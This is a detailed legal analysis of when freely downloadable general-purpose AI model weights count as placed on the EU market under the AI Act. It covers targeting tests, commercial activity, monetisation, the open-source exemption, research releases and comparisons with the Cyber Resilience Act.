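# When freely downloadable AI model weights count as placed on the EU market

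## The legal test and what depends on it

The European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other developers can build into their own products. Its duties fall on the provider of a model, and a company becomes a provider only by placing the model on the Union market. It is much less clear when this happens for a file that anyone in the world can download for free than for a physical product shipped to a European buyer.

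Suppose a US company trains a new general-purpose model and uploads its weights to a public repository. Anyone, including people in the EU, can download them for free. The documentation is in English and doesn't mention Europe.

Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, often many billions. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on. A public repository is a website, such as Hugging Face, that stores model files and lets visitors download them. The company uploads the weights once, and users start each download after that. The company may never learn who the users are or where they live.

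The rule on when duties begin comes from the law on physical goods. Most EU product-safety laws share a set of concepts and procedures called the New Legislative Framework, which centres on the moment a product first enters the EU market. The manufacturer must meet the requirements by then, and in return the product may circulate freely among the member states. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a similar aim. Its recitals (the numbered explanations before the articles) present uniform rules as a way to secure the free movement of AI-based goods and services. Recital 9 ties the rules for high-risk AI systems, the applications that the Act regulates most heavily, to the three laws that make up the framework. Those laws cover accreditation, the marketing of products and market surveillance.

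Recital 9 does not mention general-purpose models, but Article 3 has a single definition of placing on the market that covers both systems and models. The European Commission, the EU's executive and the enforcer of Chapter V, interprets that definition for models as well in line with the Blue Guide, its 2022 notice on EU product rules.

### The elements of the definition

Three points of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* contain the test:

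- Under point (3), a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, paid or free.
- Under point (9), placing on the market means the first making available of the model on the Union market.
- Under point (10), making available means supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", again paid or free, for others to distribute or use on the Union market.

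The US company's upload therefore counts as placing the model on the EU market only if it is a supply, takes place on the Union market, happens in the course of a commercial activity, and is the first such supply of that model.

The upload is easy to classify as a supply, because Recital 97 lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market, along with software libraries, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which customers use a model that stays on the company's servers) and physical copies. The repository's role adds little difficulty. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), known as the GPAI Guidelines, the Commission treats a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider.

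It is harder to tell whether the US company has placed its model on the Union market. The European Commission's examples of placing on the market include a developer's first upload of a model to a public repository or similar site "for direct download on the Union market". The company's upload seems to match the first part, but the example assumes that the download is on the Union market, which is the point in dispute. If Europeans can merely reach the download page, the answer depends largely on the Blue Guide's factors for telling when a seller is targeting EU users.

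Supplying a model for free can still count as commercial activity, since the definition covers free supply. But the term "commercial activity" must still exclude some cases. The European Commission writes in its FAQ that an open-source release "can constitute a placing on the market", which implies that some releases may not.

The requirement of a first supply applies to the model, not to each copy. If the US company had already sold API access to customers in the EU, it would have become the provider then, and the later upload of the weights would not be a new placing. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as a single model, whatever their names. Anyone else who modifies the weights becomes a provider only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The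 Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

### Companies outside the EU

Under Article 2(1)(a), the EU AI Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever they are based, so the US company's location does not exempt it.

Point (c) of the same paragraph reaches further, to companies outside the EU when the output of their AI system is used in the Union. It names only AI systems, though people sometimes cite it as if it covered everything. A model on its own is not a system; as recital 97 explains, it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The developer of bare weights therefore does not come under the Act merely because somebody uses the model's output in the Union. If point (c) did apply to models, the location of the market would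 hardly matter, because a single European reading a generated text could be enough. A company that also runs a chatbot on its model is the provider of a system too, and point (c) can apply to it in that role.

Article 3 has the same gap in its definitions of importer, distributor and "putting into service", which cover AI systems but not models. The European Commission notes that, for general-purpose models, the Act regulates only the provider. A European who downloads the weights and uploads a second copy does not take on an importer's duties for the model. If the US company's upload is not a placing on the market, Chapter V may therefore bind nobody for that model, at least until someone builds it into a system for the EU. The Commission would then treat the model as placed on the market together with the system, and the US company as the model's provider, unless the company had clearly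 excluded the EU beforehand. This treatment is based on the Guidelines and is not explicitly stated in the articles.

Three exclusions in Article 2 are unlikely to cover model weights that anyone can download and use. Paragraph 12 exempts many AI systems under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, but it too applies only to systems, not models. Paragraph 6 does cover models, but only those developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An upload that anyone may use for any purpose is hard to fit into that description. Paragraph 8 excludes research and testing only before a model reaches the market.

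### What a provider has to do

If the upload is a placing on the market, the extent of the legal obligations depends on the licence and on how much computation was used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, above 10^25 FLOP.

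For a common type of large language model, the Commission approximates the computation as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the computation, P is the number of parameters (which include the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Suppose the US company's model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well over the threshold for a general-purpose model and somewhat under the threshold for systemic risk. With the same data, a model of about 111 billion parameters would reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company near that threshold has to count more computation than the formula covers, including, for example, the computation used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible.

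The duties themselves are as follows. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers the first four rows.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Same, with open-source exemption | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, on request (Art. 53(1)(a)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build the model into AI systems (Art. 53(1)(b)) | Yes | No | Yes |
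| Policy to comply with EU copyright law (Art. 53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content (Art. 53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, for providers outside it (Art. 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification of the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity (Arts. 52 and 55) | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption removes some of a provider's duties but not its status as a provider. It requires a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The weights and the information on architecture and usage must also be public, and the Commission adds, from recital 103, that the provider must not monetise the model. A freely downloadable model can still fail the test because, in the Commission's view, a licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or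 requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The US company would have all the duties in the first column if it used a research-only licence, but would need only a copyright policy and a training summary if its licence qualified.

The licence makes no difference for models above the systemic-risk threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes, but the duties apply in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Some of these duties are difficult to reconcile with publishing the weights. For example, a provider must protect the model against theft and leakage, but it is hard to see how this would work when anyone may download the weights.

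Chapter V of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 111 gives a provider that placed its model on the market before that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that uploaded weights in early 2025 therefore has a reason to say that the upload counted as placing the model on the market. If it did not count, and the company first supplies the model on the EU market in 2026, the duties apply at once. The later deadline can also cover a new version that comes from the same pre-training run as the old model.

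Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can request information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall can do little about copies others have already downloaded. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows it to fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore EUR 15 million for any provider with turnover below EUR 500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must take proportionality into account. A provider could also be expected to contest negligence where the meaning of placing on the market is uncertain.

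### Which texts carry authority

The articles of the regulation are binding law. The recitals help interpret them but create no duties of their own. The Blue Guide, which covers product law in general, and the GPAI Guidelines do not bind providers. The Guidelines still matter a great deal in practice, because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, assessing each case individually. In them, the Commission asks readers to interpret its examples of placing on the market in line with the Blue Guide and Article 3. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the regulation authoritatively, and it may depart from the Commission's interpretation. It can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

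The ranking matters because a provider could challenge the Commission's reading before the Court. For instance, the Commission counts some purely internal uses of a model as placing it on the market, such as uses essential for a service to third parties, but it is not obvious that these involve a "supply" of the model, the term used in Article 3(10). Commentary ranks last and can be imprecise. *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes placing on the market as making a model available for "commercial or non-commercial distribution" in the EU. Read literally, this would remove the commercial-activity element from the definition. The firm also expects litigation over whom the Commission identifies as a provider.

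### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a simplification law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law did not change the definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "making available", or the first paragraph of Article 2. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 also shows no amendment to Article 53 or Article 101, and the August 2027 deadline for older models still applies. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as "generally unchanged".

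The changes mostly concern supervision. The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as CADE reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). This would affect the US company only if it offered a system of its own alongside the weights.

The Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office prefers to begin enforcement with technical compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers if those are not sufficient. The Office has held such dialogues with providers of the most advanced models since 2025. The Commission does not name any provider there or discuss how it would proceed against a release of open weights.

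## When a worldwide download is a supply on the EU market

The AI Act does not explain when a supply is "on the Union market". Sections 2.2 to 2.4 of the Blue Guide, which the Commission also uses for models, explain this for physical goods. The guidance works well for a toaster ordered from a web shop, but it is harder to apply to a file that a repository sends automatically to anyone who clicks.

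### The rules for physical goods

Under the European Commission's Blue Guide, placing a product on the market requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or another property right in it. The transfer can be a sale, loan, hire, lease or gift, and requires no physical handover. The manufacturer must have finished making the product, so a promise to build something later does not count.

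The rule applies to each unit, not to a type of product. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 identical toasters and supplies 600 of them to EU shops before a new safety law takes effect. The other 400 must meet the new law when they enter the market.

The supply must also be meant for the EU. In the Commission's view, this depends on where the supplier intends the product to ultimately be used. A part sold for a machine that will be exported does not count.

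For online sales, the Commission adds a targeting test. A product counts as available in the EU if the seller targets end users there, which means directing its activities to a member state by any means. Relevant factors include where the seller ships, the languages of the offer or ordering process, and the ways to pay. If the site delivers to the EU, accepts payment from EU customers and uses EU languages, the Commission concludes that the seller has chosen to supply them. Being able to open the website in a member state is not enough. The Commission calls physical delivery to an EU user who ordered from a seller abroad "irrefutable confirmation" that the product was placed on the market.

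A targeted offer lets the authorities inspect a product before anyone has bought it. But when an EU user buys directly from a seller abroad, the product is placed on the market only once the user has ordered a finished item and the order is confirmed. The law firm Cooley (2022) describes products as "placed on the market" when the seller targets EU users, but the Commission treats the offer and the placing as separate events.

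### Where the targeting test comes from

The test is in Article 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general law on how authorities check products on the market. The article covers products "offered for sale online or through other means of distance sales". The regulation defines end users to include professionals as well as consumers, so a seller who targets only European businesses is also covered. Article 6 does not mention accessible websites, and on that point the Commission cites it together with recital 15.

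The Court of Justice of the European Union developed the idea before the regulation existed, in *Pammer & Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), two joined cases about which country's courts should hear a dispute between a trader and a consumer. In one, an Austrian hotel sued a German guest in Austria. EU law gave consumers special protection if the trader "directs" its activities to their country. According to SCL's *Web Sites and Jurisdiction*, a commentary from a British society for technology law, it was unclear whether this required intention or only an activity that reached the country. The Court required some sign that the trader meant to do business with consumers there.

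Signs of this kind include a foreign domain name, telephone numbers with an international code, mentions of customers from other member states, and payments to a search service to reach them. An email address is not such a sign, and neither is the language or currency generally used in the trader's own country.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (C-324/09), a 2011 trade mark case about goods located outside the EU and offered on an online marketplace, the Court again found that accessibility from the EU was not enough. It gave particular importance to any statement of where the seller was willing to send the goods.

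These judgments interpret laws on jurisdiction and trade marks, so they do not determine what the AI Act means. They are still the natural starting point for a court deciding whether a website serves a particular market.

### Whether the test applies to models

Article 6 of Regulation 2019/1020 probably does not apply directly to general-purpose models. One reason is that a free release is hard to describe as an offer "for sale". A bigger reason is that the Regulation covers products under the laws listed in its first annex, and the AI Act does not appear to be among them. The AI Act's title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names the laws that the Act amended, and Regulation 2019/1020 is not one of them.

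The AI Act applies Regulation 2019/1020 to AI systems through Article 74. Models have a separate enforcement section, in which Article 88 puts the Commission in charge. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, applies a single provision of the regulation to model providers, Article 18 on procedural rights. There would be little reason to do this if the whole regulation already applied to them.

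Targeting can still help interpret the AI Act. The Act's definition of making available closely follows the one in Regulation 2019/1020, and the words "on the Union market" must be given some effect. The Commission's reliance on the Blue Guide for models also supports considering targeting. But this is a weaker basis than a binding article. The US company cannot cite a rule in the AI Act that accessibility is insufficient, nor can the Commission rely on Article 6 to treat a targeted offer as a supply.

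A court may also be cautious about the Blue Guide. In *EU's new Blue Guide* (2022), the law firm Noerr criticised the Commission for extending some legal definitions beyond their wording and presenting this as interpretation.

### Where weights do not fit

People in Lyon may be able to view the website of a shop that does not ship there. The rule on accessibility depends on this difference between access and delivery. Shipping costs money and requires an address, so a seller has to decide which countries to serve, and that decision is evidence of whom it is targeting.

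With an open download, anyone who can open the page can also get the weights, and the company never decides whether to supply a particular customer in the EU. Under the Blue Guide, the ability to download the weights in the EU can therefore be read either as mere accessibility, which is not enough to establish targeting, or as dispatch to the EU, which is important evidence of it.

The Commission's sentence on delivery does not fit downloads well. It concerns the physical delivery of a product ordered from a seller, who has normally accepted the order and an EU address. A company that posts weights on a public repository may have received neither. If a completed download in Lyon were equivalent to delivery, the first one would make the release a supply on the EU market, and the rule on accessibility would again protect only releases that no one in the EU had downloaded.

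The requirement to transfer a property right is also hard to apply to downloadable weights. An open licence lets users copy, change and share the weights. But the Commission excludes intellectual property rights, in a footnote, from the rights whose transfer counts, so the licence alone probably doesn't meet the requirement.

The copy is a better candidate for what is transferred, because the downloader receives a file that the company cannot take back, which resembles a gift. The company could object that property and possession traditionally concern physical things. But that objection would also exclude APIs, which recital 97 lists as a way to place a model on the market even though an API customer receives no copy. The transfer requirement therefore cannot apply to models in its original form, and a download comes closer to meeting it than an API does.

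### One upload, many copies

Each download creates a new copy of the weights, but the AI Act defines placing on the market as the first making available of a model, which suggests that later copies are not new placements. If every copy were a separate product, as every toaster is, a company that uploaded a model in early 2025 would be placing new products on the market with each later download. The extra time that the Act gives to older models would then be almost useless for open weights.

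The European Commission faced the same problem under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the cybersecurity of hardware and software. That law defines "making available" almost exactly as the AI Act does. The March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* treats the manufacturer as supplying "a virtually infinite number of copies" when it first offers the finished software to users in the EU.

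In the draft's example, a company first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on its website on 1 January 2028, and a customer buys a copy on 15 January. The company placed that copy on the market on 1 January. A minor update keeps the same date, but a substantial modification counts as a new placing on the market.

The final text, dated 27 July 2026, takes the same approach. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), later downloads of the same version make the product available but do not place it on the market again. Variants with different components, configurations or functions count as distinct products. The Commission's rule treating versions from one pre-training run as a single model is more lenient.

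This approach would also change the date on which weights are placed on the market. Suppose the US company targets the EU and uploads its model on 1 August 2025, and someone in Europe first downloads it on 3 August. If the first offer counts, the company placed the model on the market one day before Chapter V began to apply and has until August 2027 to comply. If the Blue Guide's rule on confirmed orders applies to downloads, the company placed it one day after Chapter V began to apply and doesn't get the extra time. The first offer is the more workable date, because the company knows when it uploaded the file but may never learn when someone in Europe first downloaded it. A company that needs an authorised representative must also appoint one before the placing, which is difficult if the date depends on someone else's download.

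Later downloads still matter for enforcement. Article 5(3) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to urgently prevent a model from being made available if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement. If each later download is a new act of making available, such an order can cover weights that a company uploaded months earlier.

Under the cybersecurity guidance, a product is placed on the market when it is first offered to users in the EU, but the guidance does not explain when making something available on a worldwide website counts as such an offer. The March draft also states that the guidance does not apply to other EU laws, although the Commission may later publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact. The general framework may also change, because the Commission's 2026 work programme includes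 a European Product Act to update it.

### Two readings of the repository example

Recital 97 lists direct download as a way to place a model on the market, but that does not mean every download does so. The dispute is over the phrase "for direct download on the Union market", which ends the European Commission's repository example in section 3.1.2 of the GPAI Guidelines.

On a broad reading, those words merely describe what a public repository does, and any open upload qualifies because people in the EU can download the file. The wording gives this reading some support, since most of the Commission's other examples require that a model be "made available for the first time on the Union market", whereas in this one the triggering event is the upload.

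The Commission's treatment of models built into AI systems also supports the broad reading. A developer that supplied its model only to a customer in Canada becomes a provider once that customer sells a system built on the model in the EU, unless the developer clearly excluded the EU. It would be odd to expect that exclusion from a developer with one Canadian customer but not from a company that gives the same model to the whole world. The Commission says in this passage that it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply.

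On a narrow reading, a download is supplied "on the Union market" only if the company is shown to have directed it at the EU. Otherwise the words would add nothing, because every unrestricted public upload would satisfy them. The Guidelines' reference to the Blue Guide and to case-by-case assessment supports this reading. If every open upload counted automatically, there would be little left to assess, at least about territory.

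In the March draft of its Cyber Resilience Act guidance, the Commission states that sharing free and open-source code on a public repository does not place it on the EU market. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent summary by cyberresilienceact.eu, reports the same position for the July text, with the qualification "generally". The reason is that the law does not regard unmonetised open-source software as a commercial activity. The location of the users plays no part in it, so the guidance does not help the narrow reading.

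The narrow reading fits the law better. The binding definition includes the phrase "on the Union market", and the broad reading would leave that phrase with no effect for anything on the internet. The wording of one example in non-binding guidelines is a weak reason to accept that result. A company that relies on the narrow reading still takes a risk, because the Commission enforces the law and has an evident interest in the broad reading.

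### Applying the factors to the US company

The US company's documentation is in English, an official EU language, which counts towards targeting if the Blue Guide's reference to "EU languages" is taken literally. Under *Pammer*, however, a trader's use of its home language is not evidence of targeting, and English is the usual language in the United States. English is also common in software documentation everywhere. The language factor is therefore neutral. A Chinese developer who writes in English has more clearly chosen a foreign audience, but not necessarily a European one.

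Payment is also neutral, because the weights are free. The lack of a European payment option would suggest something about the company's intended customers only if it charged for the download.

The remaining question is whether the company has dispatched its model to the EU. It allows downloads everywhere, including the EU, and has given no other sign of interest in European users. On the broad reading, the open download is enough to place the model on the Union market. On the narrow reading, the company probably has not placed it there, unless a court treats an unrestricted download as a decision to dispatch to the EU.

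Now suppose the company adds a German translation of the documentation and names a Frankfurt bank as a customer. German is not the usual language of the company's home country, and by naming the bank, the company advertises that it already has business in the EU. Together, these facts would probably mean that the company is targeting the EU even on the narrow reading.

Other facts are less clear. The table below applies the factors from *Pammer* and the Blue Guide to things that might accompany a release. The assessments are inferences because neither source discusses model weights.

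| Fact | Likely value as evidence of targeting |
|---|---|
| Advertising aimed at developers in the EU | Strong. It resembles paying a search service to reach foreign customers. |
| Paid support priced in euros | Strong. It shows that the company wants European customers, even if the weights are free. |
| A claim that the model works well in Italian and Polish | Moderate. These are languages of the product, not of the offer, but they suggest who should use it. |
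| A licence that grants rights worldwide | Weak. Many standard open-source licences do this, whatever audience the developer has in mind. |
| Many downloads from the EU | Weak on its own. It shows what users did, not what the company intended. |
| A contact email address | None, under *Pammer*. |

Targeting can also begin long after an upload. Suppose the US company uploaded its weights in March 2025 but added the German documentation and the reference to the bank only in March 2026. On the narrow reading, the company first placed the model on the EU market in March 2026, too late to qualify for the longer deadline for older models.

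## When a free release is a commercial activity

A release that targets the EU is a placing on the market only if the developer makes it in the course of a commercial activity. A free release can meet this condition. The articles don't define commercial activity, and the Blue Guide is again the main source of guidance.

### The business-related context

The Commission's Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Whether a supply qualifies depends on the circumstances of each case, including how regularly the supplier provides goods, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can engage in commercial activity if they operate in such a context, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally fall outside it.

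Regularity is hard to measure for weights, because a developer uploads a model once but people may download it every day for years. If each download counted, any popular upload would be a regular supply, even one by a student who did nothing more with the model. It makes more sense to count releases. Counting releases also matches the Commission's approach to software under the Cyber Resilience Act, where the first offer of a version covers all later copies of it.

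The main relevant characteristic of a general-purpose model is its cost. A training run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140,000. Few people spend that much on a hobby, so the cost is evidence of an organised activity, though universities also train models on this scale.

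The supplier's intentions probably matter most. A business can give something away for commercial reasons, such as winning customers for another service or getting developers used to its tools. The US company's business is training models, and it publishes this one under its own brand, so the release is very likely a commercial activity even if the company has not yet earned anything from the model.

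### Why monetisation is a separate question

Under the AI Act, commercial activity determines whether a developer becomes a provider. Monetisation is a separate test that determines only whether a provider loses the open-source exemption, though commentators often treat "commercial" and "monetised" as synonyms.

The developer of an openly licensed model below the systemic-risk threshold has duties under Chapter V only if it releases the model as part of a commercial activity. A developer that does so without monetising the model needs a copyright policy and a training summary. One that also monetises it has all the ordinary duties of a provider.

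*Recital 103*, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk, describes monetisation broadly. It covers charging a price, providing technical support or other services related to the component, and using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Making a component available through an open repository is not in itself monetisation. That last point concerns only the open-source relief, so an upload that is not monetised can still be a commercial activity.

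The European Commission gives more detailed examples in section 4.2.2 of the GPAI Guidelines:

| Arrangement | Monetisation, in the Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Free academic use, but payment for commercial use or use above a certain scale | Yes |
| Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access | Yes |
| Paid technical support without which the model would not work | Yes |
| The model is available only on the provider's own site, which charges for access or shows paid advertisements | Yes |
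| Access, use, modification or redistribution requires the processing of personal data | Treated the same way, unless the processing is strictly limited to the model's security and brings no commercial gain |
| Optional paid support or services, with free and open access guaranteed | No |
| A premium version with advanced features, offered alongside the free model | No |
| Transactions between microenterprises | No |

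The Commission is more lenient here than recital 103. Read literally, the recital would take the exemption away from a company that sells any support related to its model, even if nobody has to buy it. The Commission asks whether people can still use the model without paying. This approach is practical, since selling optional support doesn't make the weights any less open. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and a court could rely more on the recital's wording.

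Some developers ask users to fill in a form with their name, employer and email address before downloading a model. The Commission accepts user verification as a reasonable safety measure if it does not discriminate unfairly. But if the developer also uses the addresses for marketing, the form counts as monetisation, and the developer loses the exemption even though the download is free.

### How neighbouring laws treat free software

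The Cyber Resilience Act tied the two questions together. The 2022 proposal worried open-source developers, who feared that a broad reading of "commercial" would impose duties and fines whenever anyone published code. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023), a press release from OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, the negotiators responded by clarifying that supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer does not monetise it. Recital 18 of the adopted law contains this rule.

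The Cyber Resilience Act's signs of commercial supply resemble the AI Act's signs of monetisation. *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Mitchell, 2024) reproduced a late draft of the relevant recital. The signs in that draft included charging for the product, charging more for technical support than it actually costs, and providing a platform through which the manufacturer monetises other services. The adopted recital 15 keeps these signs.

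Regular releases alone do not make a supply commercial, and neither do donations accepted without the intention of making a profit. Non-profits that develop free software are not engaged in commercial activity if they spend all earnings after costs on non-profit objectives. The commentary *EU CRA* quoted these points from the compromise recitals during the negotiations, and the final recitals keep them in substance.

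The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act takes the same approach. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that projects offering paid enterprise editions count as commercial. Under the GPAI Guidelines, offering a premium version alongside a free model is not monetisation. A company with a paid edition can therefore be a commercial supplier and still keep the AI Act's open-source exemption, because these are separate tests.

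The 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software. Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. Under recital 14, providing such software on an open repository counts as making it available on the market only if this happens in the course of a commercial activity. Supply by non-profits is, in principle, not business-related either. Supplying software is commercial if it is done for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive has no general rule that unmonetised software is non-commercial. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

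The Cyber Resilience Act treats unmonetised open-source releases as non-commercial, but the structure of the AI Act is a strong argument against applying that rule to AI models. The AI Act's open-source exemption is available only to providers who do not monetise their models, and a developer becomes a provider only by supplying a model commercially. If every unmonetised release were non-commercial, the exemption would cover almost nobody. The legislature would also have had no reason to make these providers keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

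*Recital 89*, also on the European Commission's site, supports the same reading. It relieves third parties of certain responsibilities along the AI value chain when they release tools and components under a free and open-source licence, but expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. The legislature chose to treat these models more strictly than other open-source tools and components.

This argument shows that some unmonetised releases must be commercial, but not that all of them are. The Blue Guide's test is still needed to distinguish commercial releases from non-commercial ones, and that distinction is hardest to draw for research.

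### Research releases

Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public repository for models, published a guide called *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. According to the guide, many researchers who develop general-purpose models for scientific purposes are entirely outside the Act, as is "development outside of commercial activity". The second exclusion follows from the definition of making available, but it does little to help a university until someone decides whether a university's release is commercial.

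Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that a free release is often a commercial activity. They first argue that the Act's research exceptions do not protect publication. They read Article 2(6), the exception for purely scientific research, as covering in-house research and direct supply to a research partner, but not a public upload. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only before they are placed on the market, so it does not settle whether an upload is itself a placing on the market.

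Publishing code and models is arguably part of doing research, since conferences such as NeurIPS encourage it and other researchers need the files to reproduce the results. Wernick and Meding acknowledge this but note that, if research means systematic investigation, as a dictionary defines it, the upload comes after the research. The European Commission's FAQ does not settle whether publishing counts as research, because it only restates Article 2(6).

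If the exceptions end at publication, a university has to rely on the argument that its release isn't commercial. Wernick and Meding reject a narrow reading of that term for these reasons:

- EU product law is typically about health and safety, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which a non-commercial developer can harm too.
- The definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, and many high-risk AI systems serve public administration. If "commercial" excluded public bodies, they argue, the Act would miss much of its purpose.
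- The Act exempts personal, non-professional activity in its definition of deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems, but has no such exemption in its definition of providers.

They conclude that "commercial activity" also covers professional activity, which would include most work at a university.

The point about public authorities has limited force for AI systems. A public body that builds a system for its own use becomes a provider by putting it into service, which by definition does not require a commercial activity. The reference to public authorities in the definition of a provider would therefore still apply in many cases even if "commercial" had its ordinary meaning. The point has more force for models, which have no separate route through putting into service.

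The comparison with deployers can also support the opposite conclusion. The legislature used "professional" to define deployers and "commercial" to define making available, which suggests that it meant different things. Recital 109 also excludes people who develop or use models for "non-professional or scientific research purposes" from the duties for general-purpose models. A recital can't create an exemption by itself, but this one fits poorly with the idea that all professional research is commercial.

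A footnote in the GPAI Guidelines gives researchers some further support. The European Commission raised its computation threshold for general-purpose models after a public consultation. Its earlier examples had included several smaller models that academic groups or research non-profits had trained purely for research, which the Commission called "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". This remark explains the choice of threshold and does not exempt a university model above 10^23 FLOP, but it does suggest that the Commission was not trying to cover academic research.

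Wernick and Meding note two further objections to their view. The first is that EU law protects the freedom of science as a fundamental right. The second is that product-safety law concerns finished products, which come from industry rather than research. They answer that the Act already protects science through specific exceptions, and that an AI system which may keep adapting after deployment may never be finished. The first answer is hard to accept in full, because Wernick and Meding themselves read those exceptions as covering little. A court that found the exceptions too narrow could use the fundamental right as a reason to interpret "commercial" narrowly.

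A university's status probably does not settle whether its release is a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, non-profits can be commercial when they operate in a business-related context, so a public university can be too. But professional work is not enough by itself to make an activity commercial. Wernick and Meding, citing Michèle Finck's 2026 commentary on the Act, note that collaborations will be especially hard to classify because the partners may have quite different aims. They think research organisations are unlikely to be an enforcement priority, but fear that cautious university lawyers will discourage publication anyway. They want the Commission to state when academic publication triggers the Act.

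### Four releases

The following cases assume that each release targets the EU and that the model stays below the systemic-risk threshold.

For most hobbyists, the question of commercial activity doesn't arise, because they modify someone else's model and use too little compute to become the provider of the modified version. The US company's model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so under the Commission's indicative criterion a hobbyist would have to use more than about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to become the provider of a modified version. That is 21 times the threshold for a general-purpose model. If a wealthy hobbyist did train a model from scratch and upload it once, the upload would normally be non-commercial under the Blue Guide, and Recital 109 supports the same result. The hobbyist would then have no duties to be exempt from, so monetisation wouldn't matter for the exemption. A link for small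 donations is unlikely to make the upload commercial, but selling access to the model could.

Suppose a university research group releases one model with a paper so that others can check its results, and earns nothing from the model. The release is commercial on Wernick and Meding's reading, because it is professional, but probably not on the Blue Guide's factors. The answer is less certain if an industrial partner paid for the training and plans to use the model in its products, or if the group is preparing to found a company.

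A research-only licence helps to show a scientific purpose, but a university that uses one cannot claim the open-source exemption if a court finds the release commercial. A cautious university could therefore choose the open licence and also prepare a copyright policy and a training summary.

Suppose a non-profit foundation funded entirely by grants publishes a new model every few months, with documentation written for companies that want to build on it. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably treat comparable free software as non-commercial, and the Product Liability Directive takes the same position by default. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for non-profits, and under the Blue Guide, regular releases are evidence of commercial activity.

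This is the most uncertain of the four cases. The foundation's intentions may be charitable, but it offers businesses a steady supply of products that compete with commercial ones. A court could reasonably find that it does so in a business-related context. If it did, the foundation would still be entitled to the exemption if its licence qualified, since it does not monetise the models. In practice, the dispute would be over the copyright policy and the training summary.

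A company may put its model weights on a public repository under a qualifying licence and charge customers who prefer to run the model on its servers. The release is commercial because the free weights help create demand for the paid service.

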